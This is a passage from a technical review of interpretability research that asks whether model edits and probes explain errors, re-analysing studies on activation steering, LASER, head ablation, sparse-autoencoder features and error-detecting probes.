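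A good objection to all this is that these edits did not repair anything. Hase and colleagues kept only facts the model already got right and made it state false ones, so a table of fixed and broken answers would count every success as broken. Many layers may have room for a new false fact, while a natural error may have a single cause that an edit has to reach. They tried to meet part of this objection by also erasing facts and strengthening true answers, though strengthening an answer that is already right isn't a repair either. Tracing was hardly more useful for these edits. It helped most when they trained the model to give the true answer to a noised prompt, a task designed to resemble tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

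Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied errors closer to natural ones. They used TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones, chose the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered each along the average difference between true and false answers. They compared this with steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the heads chosen by probes worked far better (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that those heads matter for truthfulness.

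They then trained the steering direction instead of taking it from averages. For whichever heads they had selected, the training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones. With trained directions, random heads often did as well as the heads chosen by probes, and both did about as well as training across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective as training across all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

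So the first comparison mostly showed that the averaging method suits heads with accurate probes. A random control is fair only if the random components get the best edit available to them. A defender of localisation can still point out that Wang and Veitch found a slight advantage for the probe-chosen heads on multiple-choice scores, and can argue that a trained edit adds a new behaviour and needn't touch the source of the old one. But if an edit can work that way, better answers afterwards don't locate the source of the bad ones.

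An edit can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions in a feed-forward block that change which fact a model recalls when a researcher patches along them. Patching the block's entire activation, which includes those directions, had almost no effect. Patching along the directions alone had activated a dormant circuit that could produce the new answer but played no part in producing the old one. Changing the model's answer by patching along a direction therefore does not show that the model stored the fact there.

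Some newer results are more favourable to localisation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with edit success across the layers of models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 for one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 for another, Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. These comparisons concern which layers are better in general, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing may well identify a good region of a model to edit without explaining any single answer. To check whether it does so in a new model, a researcher has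 to try editing other layers too.

### Gains from blind search

If explanations were necessary for repairs, a search that ignores them should fail. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, gave an early example of one that succeeds. Their method, LASER, simplifies one weight matrix at a time. Any matrix *W* can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

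where each *u* and *v* is a vector and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the largest pieces and discards the rest, sometimes nearly all of them. The researcher tries different matrices, layers and amounts of simplification on 20% of the questions, keeps the best, and tests it on the other 80%.

This simplification raised GPT-J's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%, and Llama 2's accuracy on a test of reasoning about what people know and believe from 44.8% to 63.4%. GPT-J's accuracy at identifying a person's gender from a short biography rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but on one set of harder questions it fell from 19.6% to 19.5%. The largest improvements came from simplifying feed-forward blocks in later layers. Sharma and colleagues report that, on the factual questions, stronger simplification added correct answers without losing the ones the model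 already had. If so, the edit fixed about one error in eight on that test and lost almost no correct answers (own calculation). It also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

LASER's search doesn't use an explanation of why the model got a question wrong. Sharma and colleagues looked for one afterwards. On the questions that the edit corrected, the original model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the parts of the matrix that LASER discards, the model gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind. They suggest that the matrix holds conflicting answers, which together produce a generic word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) later offered a related account, in which feed-forward layers learn which words commonly follow others, and trimming those layers lets the model give an answer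 inferred from the context. Either account could be right, but the repair did not depend on them.

Later searches used even less information. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) created up to 5,000 versions of a language model by adding random noise to every weight. They kept the 50 that scored best on a sample of the task and chose each answer by a vote among them. On grade-school mathematics problems, voting among versions of a small Qwen model fixed wrong solutions on 12.3% of the test questions and wrongly formatted answers on another 19.0%, but it made right answers wrong on 0.7%. The versions that most improved one task tended to do worse on others.

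Without the vote, random changes are much less reliable. In *Neural Thickets*, the single best version did substantially worse than the 50 versions voting together. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a similar search found useful changes for the same kind of problem in 12 of 18 models. On average, though, only a fifth of the 20 changes it checked still helped on held-out questions, so a change selected because it helped on some questions may not help on others.

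Gan and Isola explained their gains by proposing that a large model is surrounded by a thicket of specialist models with similar weights, so that adding random noise to the weights is enough to find some. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then showed that this explanation isn't needed to account for them. On an arithmetic puzzle, noise in all the weights raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in any single layer also gave a large improvement, and noise in one component of the first layer gave at least 85% of the full gain.

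Dufour and colleagues then left the model's weights and activations alone and gave each version of the model a fixed random preference for some output tokens over others. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to all the weights. They conclude that the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting the versions that do well on a few examples, and voting, but they don't rule out that nearby specialists exist.

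If an analysis had traced the puzzle errors to one layer, a researcher might have added noise to that layer, kept the best versions and let them vote. Accuracy would have risen sharply, which would have seemed to confirm the analysis, but it would also have risen if the researcher had chosen any other layer.

### Removing attention heads that nobody has explained

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) ran a search that looks more like an interpretability-guided edit, because it ends with a short list of components. They asked whether removing a few attention heads can improve a model on a chosen task without further training. They tested three small language models on four tasks: arithmetic, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), choosing a sensible ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and writing short programs (MBPP).

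The search had two stages, both run on a discovery set of 2,000 questions, or 374 for programming. First they zeroed each head in turn and ranked the heads by the gain in accuracy, with ties going to the edit that made fewer correct answers wrong. Then they zeroed every pair and trio of the top ten heads, and chose the best single head, pair or trio. This made 741 candidate edits for the models with 576 heads and 837 for the model with 672 (own calculation). They fixed the choice before scoring it on a held-out test set, which had 1,000 questions for arithmetic, 3,270 for BoolQ, 10,042 for HellaSwag and 500 for MBPP.

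| Model | Task | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as share of initial errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40 | 83.50 | +13.10 | 44.26 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57 | 84.92 | +2.35 | 13.51 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75 | 77.05 | +1.29 | 5.34 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40 | 52.00 | +1.60 | 3.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.50 | 90.90 | +1.40 | 13.33 |
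| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 80.21 | 82.35 | +2.14 | 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 75.02 | 76.66 | +1.63 | 6.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 60.40 | 62.20 | +1.80 | 4.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 68.00 | 74.30 | +6.30 | 19.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BoolQ | 78.72 | 81.25 | +2.54 | 11.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 71.64 | 73.78 | +2.14 | 7.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 47.80 | 53.00 | +5.20 | 9.96 |

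Accuracy rose in all 12 cases. The last column gives the lowest fix rate that could have produced each gain, because each answer the edit broke would need another fix to offset it. The most striking result is in arithmetic, where removing at most three heads from SmolLM3 gave a net 131 more correct answers out of 1,000. The two smallest programming gains, a net eight and nine answers, could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues also say they don't yet know how much the chosen heads would change with a different discovery set.

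Nguyen and colleagues point out that ablating a head doesn't reveal what it was computing, and they don't claim that the removed heads were causing the errors. In their toy model, removing a head helps one task even though nothing was wrong with the head.

In the toy model, an input contains a number *U*, either +1 or −1 at random, together with a second number of the same kind that depends on the task. In task A the second number is *V*, the right output is *bV*, and *U* is a distraction. In task B the second number is *W* and the right output is *aU* + *cW*. The model predicts *w*₀*U* + *w*₁*V* + *w*₂*W*, and has to use the same coefficients for both tasks. Its average squared errors are

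error on A = *w*₀² + (*w*₁ − *b*)²,

error on B = (*w*₀ − *a*)² + (*w*₂ − *c*)².

Task A needs *w*₀ to be 0 and task B needs it to be *a*. Training on both tasks equally gives the compromise *w*₀ = *a*/2, with *w*₁ = *b* and *w*₂ = *c*. Each task then has an error of *a*²/4, and no other coefficients give a lower total.

The model has three attention heads, and each coefficient is the sum of their contributions. The training objective fixes only the sums, so any split among the heads would fit equally well. Nguyen and colleagues prove that after training from small random starting values, each coefficient comes almost entirely from one head. A head's contribution is roughly the product of four small parameters, and each parameter grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other three, so growth is very slow at first and then very fast. The first head to grow quickly fits the coefficient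 and leaves almost no error for the others to correct.

Each head is equally likely to get each coefficient, so the chance that the head responsible for *U* has neither of the other two is (2/3)², or 4/9. In that case, removing the head sets *w*₀ to 0 and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The error on task A falls from *a*²/4 to zero, but the error on task B rises from *a*²/4 to *a*².

Training had reached the best possible compromise between tasks, and the head contributed to it. The edit moved the model away from that compromise in favour of one task. Anyone who tested only task A would see a perfect repair and might wrongly conclude that training had left a fault in the head.

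The toy model is far simpler than a language model. Its designers supplied the features in advance and kept them from interacting, and Nguyen and colleagues say it may not explain their results. The table doesn't show whether it does, because it gives each edit's effect only on the task the edit was chosen for. If the same conflict exists in SmolLM3, removing its three or fewer "arithmetic" heads should make the model worse at something else.

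### Features that respond to words and not to reasoning

Researchers can check what an SAE feature responds to before editing it, but this helps avoid these problems only if they interpret the feature correctly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that researchers select for being more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. These solutions contain many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature could be more active on them just because it detects those phrases.

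Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active, although the text contained no more reasoning than before. That range includes small effects, but in the main experiments between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

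The test covered 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. A language model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then had up to ten rounds to produce two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. In one typical case, a feature that seemed to mark the start of a plan was responding to phrases used to introduce plans.

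This test is strict, because ten rounds of deliberate attack might rule out many useful features, and a feature that responds partly to reasoning and partly to wording would fail. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, with no single one tracking it. They also give a reason to expect SAEs to favour wording. Suppose a cue word has strength *a* along one direction, while the reasoning has total strength *b* spread over *k* − 1 other directions, with about *b*/√(*k* − 1) in each. In their simplified SAE, a sparsity penalty of λ reduces every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. A strong cue keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2, but if *k* is large, nearly all the coefficients for the reasoning become zero.

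They also steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its three top-ranked features, and none helped. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On difficult science questions, it scored 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it.

Ma and colleagues argue that even if steering had improved accuracy, this would not have shown that a feature encodes reasoning. Steering along a feature that detects only the word "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then go back and check its work, because that is what usually follows the word in its training text. Accuracy could then rise even though the feature doesn't encode checking. They cite earlier work in which simple changes to wording and length improved scores on the same kind of benchmark. By the same reasoning, the failures in their steering experiment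 don't show that the features are unrelated to reasoning, and their evidence for that claim comes from the counterexamples.

### What would make a repair informative

Explanations can still be tested. Most of the repairs above are uninformative because they would have counted as successes whichever errors they fixed. But an explanation of an error should also identify which other errors share its cause. A researcher can list those errors before running the edit on the held-out test set, and expect the edit to fix them and leave the rest.

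Suppose, hypothetically, that a model makes 200 errors, the explanation attributes 60 of them to the chosen component, and the edit fixes 20. If the edit fixed errors regardless of their cause, about six of the 20 would be among those 60. If 16 are, the explanation has identified something about those errors that affects whether the edit fixes them. If only six are, the result doesn't support the explanation, though the edit may still be worth using.

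The list also has to be more accurate than a simple baseline. For some wrong answers, the model gave the right answer nearly as much probability, so almost any disturbance can correct them. A list made up mostly of these cases would look accurate even if the explanation were wrong. To check for this, the researcher can make a second list from the model's probabilities alone and compare it with the first, or test whether an equally strong edit to other components fixes the same questions.

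Several of the accounts above imply such predictions. If LASER works by removing a clash that produces generic words, on a new set of questions it should mostly fix errors where the model answered "the" or "of", and rarely those where it named the wrong city. If a feature improves reasoning only by prompting the model to write "wait", the gain should disappear when researchers block that word. And if removing a head helps arithmetic because the head serves some competing task, a researcher who understands the head should be able, before testing, to name that task and predict which answers on it will become wrong.

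## The view that internal signals detect errors better than they repair them

A probe that predicts when a model's answer is wrong is useful even if no edit can correct the answer, because the answer can be sent to a person, a slower method or another model. Several recent studies found that probes detect errors that steering fails to correct. If that pattern is general, a model's internals are best used to trigger review.

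Detecting errors ought to be easier than repairing them. A detector only has to produce a score, and it can use anything that tends to accompany errors, while an edit has to lead the model to the right answer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with computer programs. One failing program may need a different boundary condition, another a missing update, and a third a different algorithm. All three are labeled "fails", so a direction that averages over them contains little information about which change to make.

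Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For DiffuCoder, a model that writes code by repeatedly revising partly masked text, a probe scored 0.84 at telling passing from failing attempts at the same problem. When Miglani and colleagues steered the model along the probe's direction, it solved 14 of 30 tasks, compared with 15 without steering and five when they steered the opposite way. The large drop shows that the direction has some connection with working code, even though steering along it did not increase the number of tasks solved.

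### Why the best probe can be a poor direction for steering

There is also a geometric reason, which applies even when every error needs the same change. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions for the two uses. Let Δμ be the usual steering direction, the difference between the average activations with and without some property. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group. The family is

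*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher sets. When λ is large, *w* is nearly the same as Δμ. When λ is smaller, *w* avoids directions in which activations vary a lot within each group, and this makes it a better classifier.

An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first is a signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. The signal is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers the signal exactly, so (1, −1) is a perfect probe. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first entry, so Δμ is (1, 0). Steering along the probe changes the second entry as much as the first, although the second is unrelated to truth.

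Sadeghi and Becker tested three language models on truthfulness and sentiment. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all directions disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe moved the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering along Δμ. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probing direction was.

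This supports the view that a signal can detect errors without being useful for repairing them, but it also weakens some of the evidence for that view. A researcher who steers along a probe's own weights and sees no gain may simply have chosen a bad direction.

### Four attempts to correct a triage model

Basu and colleagues tested this view directly in medical triage, using 400 short patient cases. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard that required action and 256 were benign. The language model Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the hazards, missed 79, and raised 40 false alarms. A probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

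Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using that signal to improve answers. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can set by hand. For each case, they set the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard to fixed values. They scored this on the 200 physician-written cases, where the model had missed 85 hazards and caught 47.

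The other three methods edited Qwen. For SAE steering, they trained an autoencoder on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average value in detected hazards, or to twice that. They call the next method activation patching, but it was really steering at layer 22 along the average difference between detected and missed hazards. The fourth method, truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering, did nearly the same thing at layer 23, so the study compares closer to three kinds of edit than four.

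| Edit | Misses fixed | Detections broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Hazard concepts set high | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| SAE features, either setting | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
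| TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Concept steering was no better than changing random concepts (*p* = 0.84). After the random change, Steerling flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed and 38% of those it had caught (own calculation), so its first answer hardly predicted its second. Oddly, switching the hazard concepts off was one of the better settings for fixing missed hazards.

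In the SAE experiment, Basu and colleagues report that no output changed, even with random features or doubled values. They edited the residual stream by rebuilding it from the SAE's features. An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, so one would expect at least a few words to change. They suggest that later layers compensated, because information can bypass a single layer through the residual stream. But if the rebuilt version replaced the original at every position, no unedited information was left to bypass the edit. A fault in how they applied the edit would explain the result equally well.

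The remaining method, TSV steering, has the best result in the table. At strength 5, it had a net gain of 10, while a random direction made things worse, so the TSV direction probably matters. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for a random control at strength 10. They also fitted the vector on the same cases they used to score it.

### Problems with the triage comparison

The counts cover only the 144 hazards. Basu and colleagues don't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases, and its effect there could reverse the result. A model that answered "hazard" every time would fix all 79 misses and break none of the 65 detections. The TSV points from missed hazards towards detected ones, so it may make the model more likely to answer "hazard" whether or not there is one. Before steering, Qwen had correctly cleared 216 benign cases. If steering turned 16 of those, about 7%, into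 false alarms, the net gain of 15 would become a loss (own calculation).

The unedited and edited runs also used different decoding methods. The baseline run sampled at temperature 1.0, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, while the runs with patching and TSV steering used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Some answers would change because of this difference alone. At strength 1, patching, TSV steering and the random direction all fixed five to seven misses and broke the same number of detections, which is roughly what a change of decoding might do. An unedited greedy run would show how many of these changes came from the edits.

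Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. They subtract Qwen's sensitivity, the share of hazards it caught (45.1%), from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). These measures aren't comparable, because AUROC measures ranking without depending on a threshold, while sensitivity depends on how readily the model answers "hazard" and would reach 100% if it always did. Accuracy is a fairer basis for comparison. The probe was right on 96.3% of cases and the model on 70.3%, a gap of 26 points (own calculation), though the rule for scoring answers and the mix of data sources also affect that figure.

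The probe is still far better than the best edit. It made 15 errors on 400 cases, so it must have flagged at least 64 of the hazards that Qwen missed, compared with 19 for the best edit, and raised at most 15 false alarms (own calculation).

But for a yes-or-no question, a good detector can also correct errors. A hospital could raise accuracy by 26 points without steering by replacing the model's verdict with the probe's. The triage results therefore show that steering made poor use of the signal, not that the signal can't correct errors.

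The probe results also don't show that the model had worked out the right answer and failed to use it. Basu and colleagues trained the probe on the physicians' judgments, which the model never saw. Even at the earliest layer they tested, the probe was 95.5% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.964. Little of the model's computation has happened by that layer, so a trained classifier may be able to predict the judgments from the words of the case. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone would show how much the activations add.

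### Program errors and an alarm that rarely stays silent

Detection and repair are easier to tell apart in code, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't supply the right one. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Gemma-2-2b on 1,000 short Python problems, each with three tests that the program had to pass. They used half the problems to choose SAE features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for analysis.

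They used different rules to choose features for detection and steering. For detection, they wanted a feature whose strength, when active, differed most between problems the model would get right and problems it would get wrong. For steering, they wanted a feature that was active much more often on one group than on the other. They then raised the steering strength to the value that fixed the most errors, without counting the programs that steering broke.

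Steering fixed 4.04% of wrong programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. The model started at 29.9% accuracy, so

net gain = 0.701 × 0.0404 − 0.299 × 0.1466 ≈ −0.015,

a loss of 1.5 percentage points. The rates fit 11 fixed errors out of 272 and 17 broken answers out of 116, or six fewer correct programs out of 388 (own calculation). The same rates would improve only a model with less than about 22% accuracy. Tahimic and Cheng call the fix rate statistically significant, but one of their two comparisons was with the unsteered model, which fixes nothing by definition, so any fix at all would pass.

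They conclude that steering has serious costs but that the detector works well as an alarm. Its F1 score was 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong programs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The detector had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. But 70.1% of the programs were wrong, so flagging every program would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the detector's (own calculation). If Tahimic and Cheng scored the detector on the same 388 programs, it left about seven unflagged, and about four of those were wrong. The detector's AUROC was only about 0.6.

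They also report that the F1 rose to 0.986 when they increased the randomness of the model's output. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean better detection, since flagging every program would score the same if about 97% of them failed (own calculation). This study is often a poor fit for the argument that internals detect errors better than they repair them, because neither detection nor repair worked in it.

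### Stronger detectors

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a much better detector, a probe trained on a small Qwen model's activations at the end of 100 worked solutions to mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, the probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for checking whether five sampled answers agreed and 0.67 for asking the model for its confidence.

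They then tried to correct the errors. Removing the probe's direction from the activations raised the small model's accuracy from 53% to 56% at best, and lowered it to 47% at the highest strength. A larger model went from 60% to 64%. In a separate test on problems the models sometimes solved, subtracting the direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages fit a test of 15 problems, so the model went from five correct answers to seven (own calculation). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. This conclusion is too strong, because they steered along the probe's own weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be a poor choice for steering truthfulness.

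Yuan and colleagues' most informative failure came from using the probe to choose between solutions rather than to edit activations. The small model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the probe's choice was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% of the problems. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 ought to do better, unless it mainly detects which problems are hard. On 18 problems that the model solved only some of the time, the average scores for right and wrong solutions differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 (own calculation). A measure of difficulty is good enough for deciding what to review, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

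A probe can also detect an error without predicting its consequences. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an early step of an arithmetic problem and let five models continue. Probes detected the planted error with AUROCs above 0.98, but predicted whether it would spoil the final answer no better than guessing, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.53.

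Even a working probe may add little to what the model's output already shows. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on trivia questions. In the five largest, the probability a model gave its own answer detected errors better than the probe did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.75 for the answer probability and 0.67 for the probe. Miglani and colleagues likewise found that probes had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence. Roy and colleagues see the probe's advantage in timing, because it can flag a question before the model has written anything.

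Roy and colleagues also report that steering corrected none of the wrong answers, about 2,400 in total (own calculation), at any of six strengths in any of the seven models. Almost any disturbance should correct a few near misses, so the complete lack of corrections may mean that the edit, made at one layer and one position, was too weak for the test to be informative.

The best evidence against steering comes from errors that a model can already avoid. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. If steering can repair any errors, it should repair these. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 test questions, and none gave a reliable gain. The edits were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of answers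 in the three conditions Liu examined closely. The same code worked when Liu used it to steer refusals.

Liu's explanation is that the direction for these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for the task. Removing the error direction fixed 131 answers and broke 177, while removing ten random directions, one at a time, changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average. If the directions do overlap, a probe can still read the error signal, but an edit also disturbs what the model needs for the task.

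### Steering only when a probe predicts an error

The obvious reply is to leave correct answers alone. Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when their detector predicts an error, though they didn't test it. The effect depends on both the edit and the detector. Suppose the detector flags a share *s* of the errors and a share *a* of the correct answers, and that the edit fixes and breaks flagged answers at its usual rates *f* and *b*. With initial accuracy *p*,

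net gain = (1 − *p*)*sf* − *pab*,

which is positive when

*f*/*b* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*a*/*s*).

A good detector makes *a*/*s* small, which lowers the threshold. For the Python programs, *f*/*b* is 0.28 and *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.43, so *a*/*s* would have to be below about 0.65. At the published setting, the detector flags nearly everything, so *a*/*s* is 0.99. A stricter setting would help, but with an AUROC of 0.6 and bell-shaped scores, the best setting would gain less than one program in a thousand. Even a perfect detector would gain only 2.8 percentage points, because the edit fixes so few errors (own calculations).

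Error signals are also harder to act on when their targets are rare. *VERS* (2026) describes steering that discourages a reasoning model from doubting its own work, in order to shorten its answers. Only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a probe could predict these useful episodes with an AUROC of 0.84. Switching off the steering when the probe predicted a useful episode did not improve the balance between accuracy and length. If the probe's scores followed bell curves, a threshold that caught three quarters of the useful episodes would also flag about a quarter of the rest, so at most one flag in 18 would be correct (own calculation).

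Other results are mixed. On 300 questions, Liu steered only when a probe predicted an error and found no significant gain. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reports that a method called MERA improved accuracy more than fixed-strength steering, mainly on tasks with labelled answers. MERA steers only when a probe's predicted error passes a threshold, and steers more strongly when the predicted error is larger. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) proposes recalculating the correction from the current activations whenever an attention head drifts towards a pattern associated with errors. This at least addresses the objection that different errors need different changes.

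Selective steering has clearer successes when much the same response works every time, as with refusals, than when each corrected answer has to suit its question. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), constant steering made a model refuse 96% of unsafe requests in one test, up from 58%, but cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 68.8% to 36.0%. When steering was applied only to requests that a classifier judged unsafe, the model still refused 86% of unsafe requests, and its accuracy was 66.2%.

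A probe can also trigger rewriting instead of steering. Whenever the probe fired, Goel and colleagues had the model write several new versions of the step, then kept the one with the lowest error score. This fixed four answers and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-3B it broke one answer and fixed more than one. These numbers are small, and the method used about ten times as much compute.

### Editing several layers or training the model

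Basu and colleagues suggest that steering several layers at once might stop later layers from undoing the edit. When Liu tried this, steering three layers changed accuracy by +0.2 points and steering five changed it by −1.6, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. On 300 science and mathematics questions, steering several layers lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. If the error direction is entangled with useful computation, as Liu argues, adding it in more places would probably not help.

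Training is more promising. Basu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both propose it without testing it. Liu took a step in that direction by training a small network that adjusts the activations differently for each input, using the same examples of right and wrong reasoning as the fixed directions. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104, a gain of 2.8 points (*p* = 0.025). So a more flexible edit could use the signal where 29 fixed ones could not, though it also broke about one in eight correct answers (own calculation).

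### What review costs

Someone or something still has to deal with a flagged answer. Liu used a probe to withhold the 40% of answers most likely to be wrong, and accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Of the roughly 509 withheld answers, about 211 were wrong and 298 were right (own calculation), so a reviewer would check more correct answers than wrong ones. The probe's AUROC on these questions was 0.61, far below the figures for triage and mathematics. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 72.7% accuracy on all the questions, but used ten times as much computation.

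Another option is to steer the model towards admitting that it doesn't know, which is again a single response that suits many questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. This large effect counts against any general claim that internal signals are only readouts with no influence on behavior.

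Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. They called an error uncertain if the model rarely repeated it in five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it at least four times. Steering raised the share of questions the models declined by 18 to 44 percentage points for uncertain errors, and by 1 to 7 points for questions they had answered correctly. Restricting the steering to questions that a probe flagged met the preset standard in only one model, Qwen. But when both approaches lost the same share of correct answers, the restricted version caught more uncertain errors in all three models.

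Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt. It also left most confident errors in place, raising the share that became "I don't know" by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The probe flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, but it separated the two no better than the spread of the model's probabilities for its first word did.

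## Whether the edited components cause the errors

After repairing a model, a researcher still has to check whether the edited components cause the wrong answers, and whether editing other components or changing the prompt would have fixed just as many. Suppose an attention head biases a model towards answering "no". Switching it off may fix some errors, but so may adding a small bonus to the score for "yes", which requires no analysis of the model.

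### Circuits that reproduce the right answers but not the errors

Researchers often look for components by studying a task that the model does well. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether components found this way also account for the model's mistakes. Its main task was indirect object identification, or naming the person who receives something. For example, the correct continuation of "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" is "Sara". The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, and its answer was whichever of the two names it scored higher. It wrongly scored the repeated name higher on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

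An earlier study manually identified a 26-head circuit for this task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer later heads away from it, and a group called Name Movers copies the remaining name into the answer. Researchers test such a circuit by keeping its heads running on the prompt and ablating every other head. Mean ablation replaces each outside head's output with its average over prompts that use the same sentence template but three different names. Resample ablation uses the output from a single such prompt instead. The circuit passes the test if the ablated model still behaves like the full one.

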